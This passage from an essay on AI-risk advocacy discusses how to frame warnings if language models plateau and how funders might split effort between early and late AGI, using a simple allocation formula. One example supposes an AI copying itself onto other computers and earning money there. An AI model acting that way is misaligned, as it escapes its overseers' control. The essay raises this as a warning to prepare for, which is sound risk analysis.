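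The public may not reason this way. Byrnes complains that many people already assume that either language models will become AGI within a few years or AGI is hype. A plateau would push them towards concluding that it is hype. He accepts that advocates had a reason to focus on language models, since people had paid little attention to decades of warnings about some future AI and began to listen when the warnings were about systems they could see for themselves.

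This focus also helps researchers who want to replace language models. They can agree with the critics and present their own work as safer, using words such as "controllability" and "robustness". Byrnes believes most of them are sincere, but considers their work the most dangerous in the field. If he is right, a plateau could weaken public concern while increasing interest in that research.

Advocates could protect themselves by giving probabilities and by linking warnings to abilities instead of dates. For example, they could warn about what would follow if an AI could copy itself onto other computers and earn money there. That warning would be just as relevant in 2035 if no AI had done so by then.

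### Dividing effort between early and late AGI

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks people trying to reduce the risk of extinction put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. His opponent in the debate, Abram Demski, favours an early date. But according to Benson-Tilsen's page, Demski admits that his median estimate ranges from less than ten years away to decades away, depending on which colleagues he has talked to recently. That variation is a good reason not to base every plan on the same date.

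A simple model shows what the division depends on. Suppose a funder splits a budget between work for early AGI and work for late AGI, and each doubling of spending on either adds the same benefit. Let p be the chance that AGI comes early. Let w be the value of work done now for the late case, compared with work done now for the early case. The best share for the early case is:

p / (p + w(1 − p))

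If p is 50% and w is 1, the funder should split the money equally between work for early AGI and work for late AGI. If other people can do the work for late AGI later, w might be 0.5, and the early share rises to 67%. If that work needs a long time to build up, w might be 2, and the early share falls to 33%. For a funder who gives early AGI only a 10% chance, the early share is 18% when w is 0.5 and 5% when w is 2.

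Byrnes's scenario implies a high value of w. If the new method goes from seeming irrelevant to being superhuman in two years or less, researchers can't wait for it to appear before they start work. He says we should prepare both for AGI arriving in 5 years and for it arriving in 25, and points out that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for climate change, infrastructure and retirement. Reward design, secure test environments and laws based on what AI systems can do would help in either case, so a funder unsure about dates could support those first.

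### Harms that don't depend on the answer

Today's systems can do serious damage even if gradient descent never produces human-level AI. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes a model giving expert-level help with making a biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. A model doesn't need to learn as efficiently as a person to do either. Kannegieter, who doubted that AGI was near, also warned about political deepfakes.

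Job losses don't depend on human-like learning either. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that AI could automate many jobs quickly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people do.
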